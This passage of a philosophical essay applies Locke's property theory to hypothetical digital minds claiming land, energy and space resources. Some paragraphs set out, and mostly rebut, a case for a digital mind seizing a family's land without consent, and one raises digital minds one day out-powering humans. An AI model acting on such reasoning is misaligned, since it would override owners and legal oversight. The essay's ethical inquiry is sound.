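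The newcomer could answer that the good that spoils is sunlight, which nobody can store. But by that standard, nearly everyone violates Locke's spoilage limit. Rooftops, car parks and wheat fields leave most of their sunlight unused, and so would the newcomer's panels, since ordinary solar panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity.

So the newcomer can claim only that it would gain more from the land than the family does. Concluding from this that it may take the land is utilitarian reasoning, not Locke's. He comes closest to it when he says a country should prefer "numbers of men" to large dominions, but he was advising princes to attract people by protecting the fruits of their work. Taking land from one owner to suit another would drive people away.

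The newcomer may not need the land. Four megawatts from the grid, at five cents a kilowatt-hour, costs about $1.75 million a year, or the same $440 for each mind. A mind that can earn that can live in a data centre somewhere else. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if minds and hardware multiplied without limit, wages might fall to the cost of running a mind, which would be barely enough for minds to live on and might be too little for humans. A digital mind that isn't allowed to earn anything has a much more serious grievance, and the remedy is the right to work for pay.

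### Back to whom, and on whose word

If a family's neglected meadow does count as waste, Locke opens it to anyone, not just to whoever would use it best. A landless neighbour with a few goats would have as good a claim as a digital mind, and the family could probably reclaim the meadow by mowing it. If the digital mind got there first, it would have to leave enough, and as good, for everyone else, including any digital minds copied later.

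Locke thought that natural limits kept property claims small. "No man's labour could subdue, or appropriate all", he wrote, and nobody could consume more than a small part. But those limits come from human bodies. A mind that copies itself could work every acre on Earth and use all the electricity it got from them. The spoilage proviso, which lets people own only what they can use, would therefore still restrain humans but hardly restrain such minds.

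Locke's rule against waste would restrain digital minds when their computers stood idle. Suppose the hall on the meadow has room for 4,000 minds and runs only 2,500 at night. The unused computing time is lost, like uneaten plums, and can't be stored like copper. The standard that the newcomer applied to the family would let any other mind move in. If higher output were enough to justify a takeover, a newer model that did the same work on half the power could evict all 4,000. Shulman and Bostrom expect something like this to happen anyway, with owners frequently erasing "obsolete" minds to make room for more profitable ones. A prudent newcomer would want a rule that protects holders who are not the most productive, and that rule would also protect the family.

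The last step, taking the land without consent, is hard to defend while both sides live under the same law, because for Locke that law settles who owns what. But a digital mind might not live under that law in the relevant sense. If a state gives the mind no rights, does not let it bring a case and treats it as equipment, the mind has not joined a community with the family. In Locke's terms the two are still in a state of nature, where an owner who lets grass rot on the land can lose title to it.

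This is probably the best argument a newcomer could make for acting alone, but owners can easily answer it by letting digital minds into the courts. Without a court, the newcomer would be judging its own case, as the Massachusetts colonists did when they decided which woods the Indians were using.

### Enough, and as good, in space

Locke called the ocean "that great and still remaining common of mankind". Space is a much larger common. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that most future resources lie off the planet, even counting only the Solar System. A hundred acres of panels in constant sunlight near the Earth, converting a fifth of it to electricity, would produce about 110 megawatts, enough for 110,000 minds. The panels would need a way to shed heat and would be expensive to launch and repair, but digital minds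 don't need air or soil, so orbit might suit them better than land on Earth.

Locke says that someone who leaves as much as another can use "does as good as take nothing at all". By that standard, if digital minds can reach space, humans who keep the whole Earth have taken almost nothing. This is the owners' best answer to the complaint that all land is already owned.

A digital mind running on a company's server can't launch itself into space, so unclaimed resources there don't help it unless someone sells it passage. Those resources may not stay unclaimed either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever gets there first might turn a short technological lead into lasting dominance without making anyone else worse off in absolute terms. That outcome would pass Nozick's test for a just appropriation, which is a good reason to doubt the test. Possible safeguards include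 a ban on owning space resources, a requirement for United Nations approval, or limits that start once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Human owners who want to answer newcomers' claims by pointing to unclaimed resources in space have a strong reason to support such rules.

Unlimited copying of digital minds would eventually exhaust even the common resources of space, so claiming those resources would leave "enough, and as good" for others only if something limited the copying. Suppose digital minds already used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and their numbers doubled every year. They would need the Sun's entire output after about 31 years. A year later they would need a second star, and the nearest is more than four light years away.

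### Claimants made to order

Each new mind would begin life with needs that somebody else had given it, on a planet where every acre already had an owner. Shulman and Bostrom describe how firms that kept erasing minds and replacing them with better ones could create enormous numbers of very short lives, each of which could have been long. Dying young when others can live for centuries seems a serious loss, and it might give these minds an especially strong claim to help. Locke gives the needy a right to other people's surplus, and he makes no exception for people whose parents were reckless.

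A digital mind's need may be less urgent than a starving person's, because a mind that loses power may only stop, while the person dies. Alexander and Simon distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it while someone keeps its weights and current state. On many theories of identity, the same mind can later resume. Owners with little to spare might therefore satisfy the charity right for a while by paying for storage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a record of every connection in a human brain would take about 100 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. But storage only postpones the owners' obligation, because a mind that is never restarted loses as much as one that is deleted.

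Under Mill's rule, whoever made the minds should pay first. At a 4% return, about $11,000 would cover one mind's electricity indefinitely, so a bond for 4,000 minds would be about $44 million, plus the cost of replacing their chips. A firm that couldn't raise the money would have to make fewer minds. If it went bankrupt anyway, taxing everyone to keep the minds running would be fairer than taking one family's meadow.

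Without such a rule, the charity right would be easy to abuse. A developer whose offer the family had refused could create 4,000 minds in a rented shed next door, let their funding run out, and invite them to claim the family's land. The more sympathetic the minds were, the better this would work. The minds would still have a right to help, but the risk of abuse is another reason to provide it as electricity or money rather than land.

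Human owners may also not always be the stronger side. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that Russia increased its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Digital minds might one day have better technology than humans, and they might regard people who walk in a field ten days a year much as Winthrop regarded people who hunted in a forest. For now, humans decide which minds count as persons and whether digital minds may own anything. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds with equal moral status would be akin to racial supremacy. If the law let the stronger side decide who counts as a person, or what counts as use, humans would benefit now but could later lose their land.
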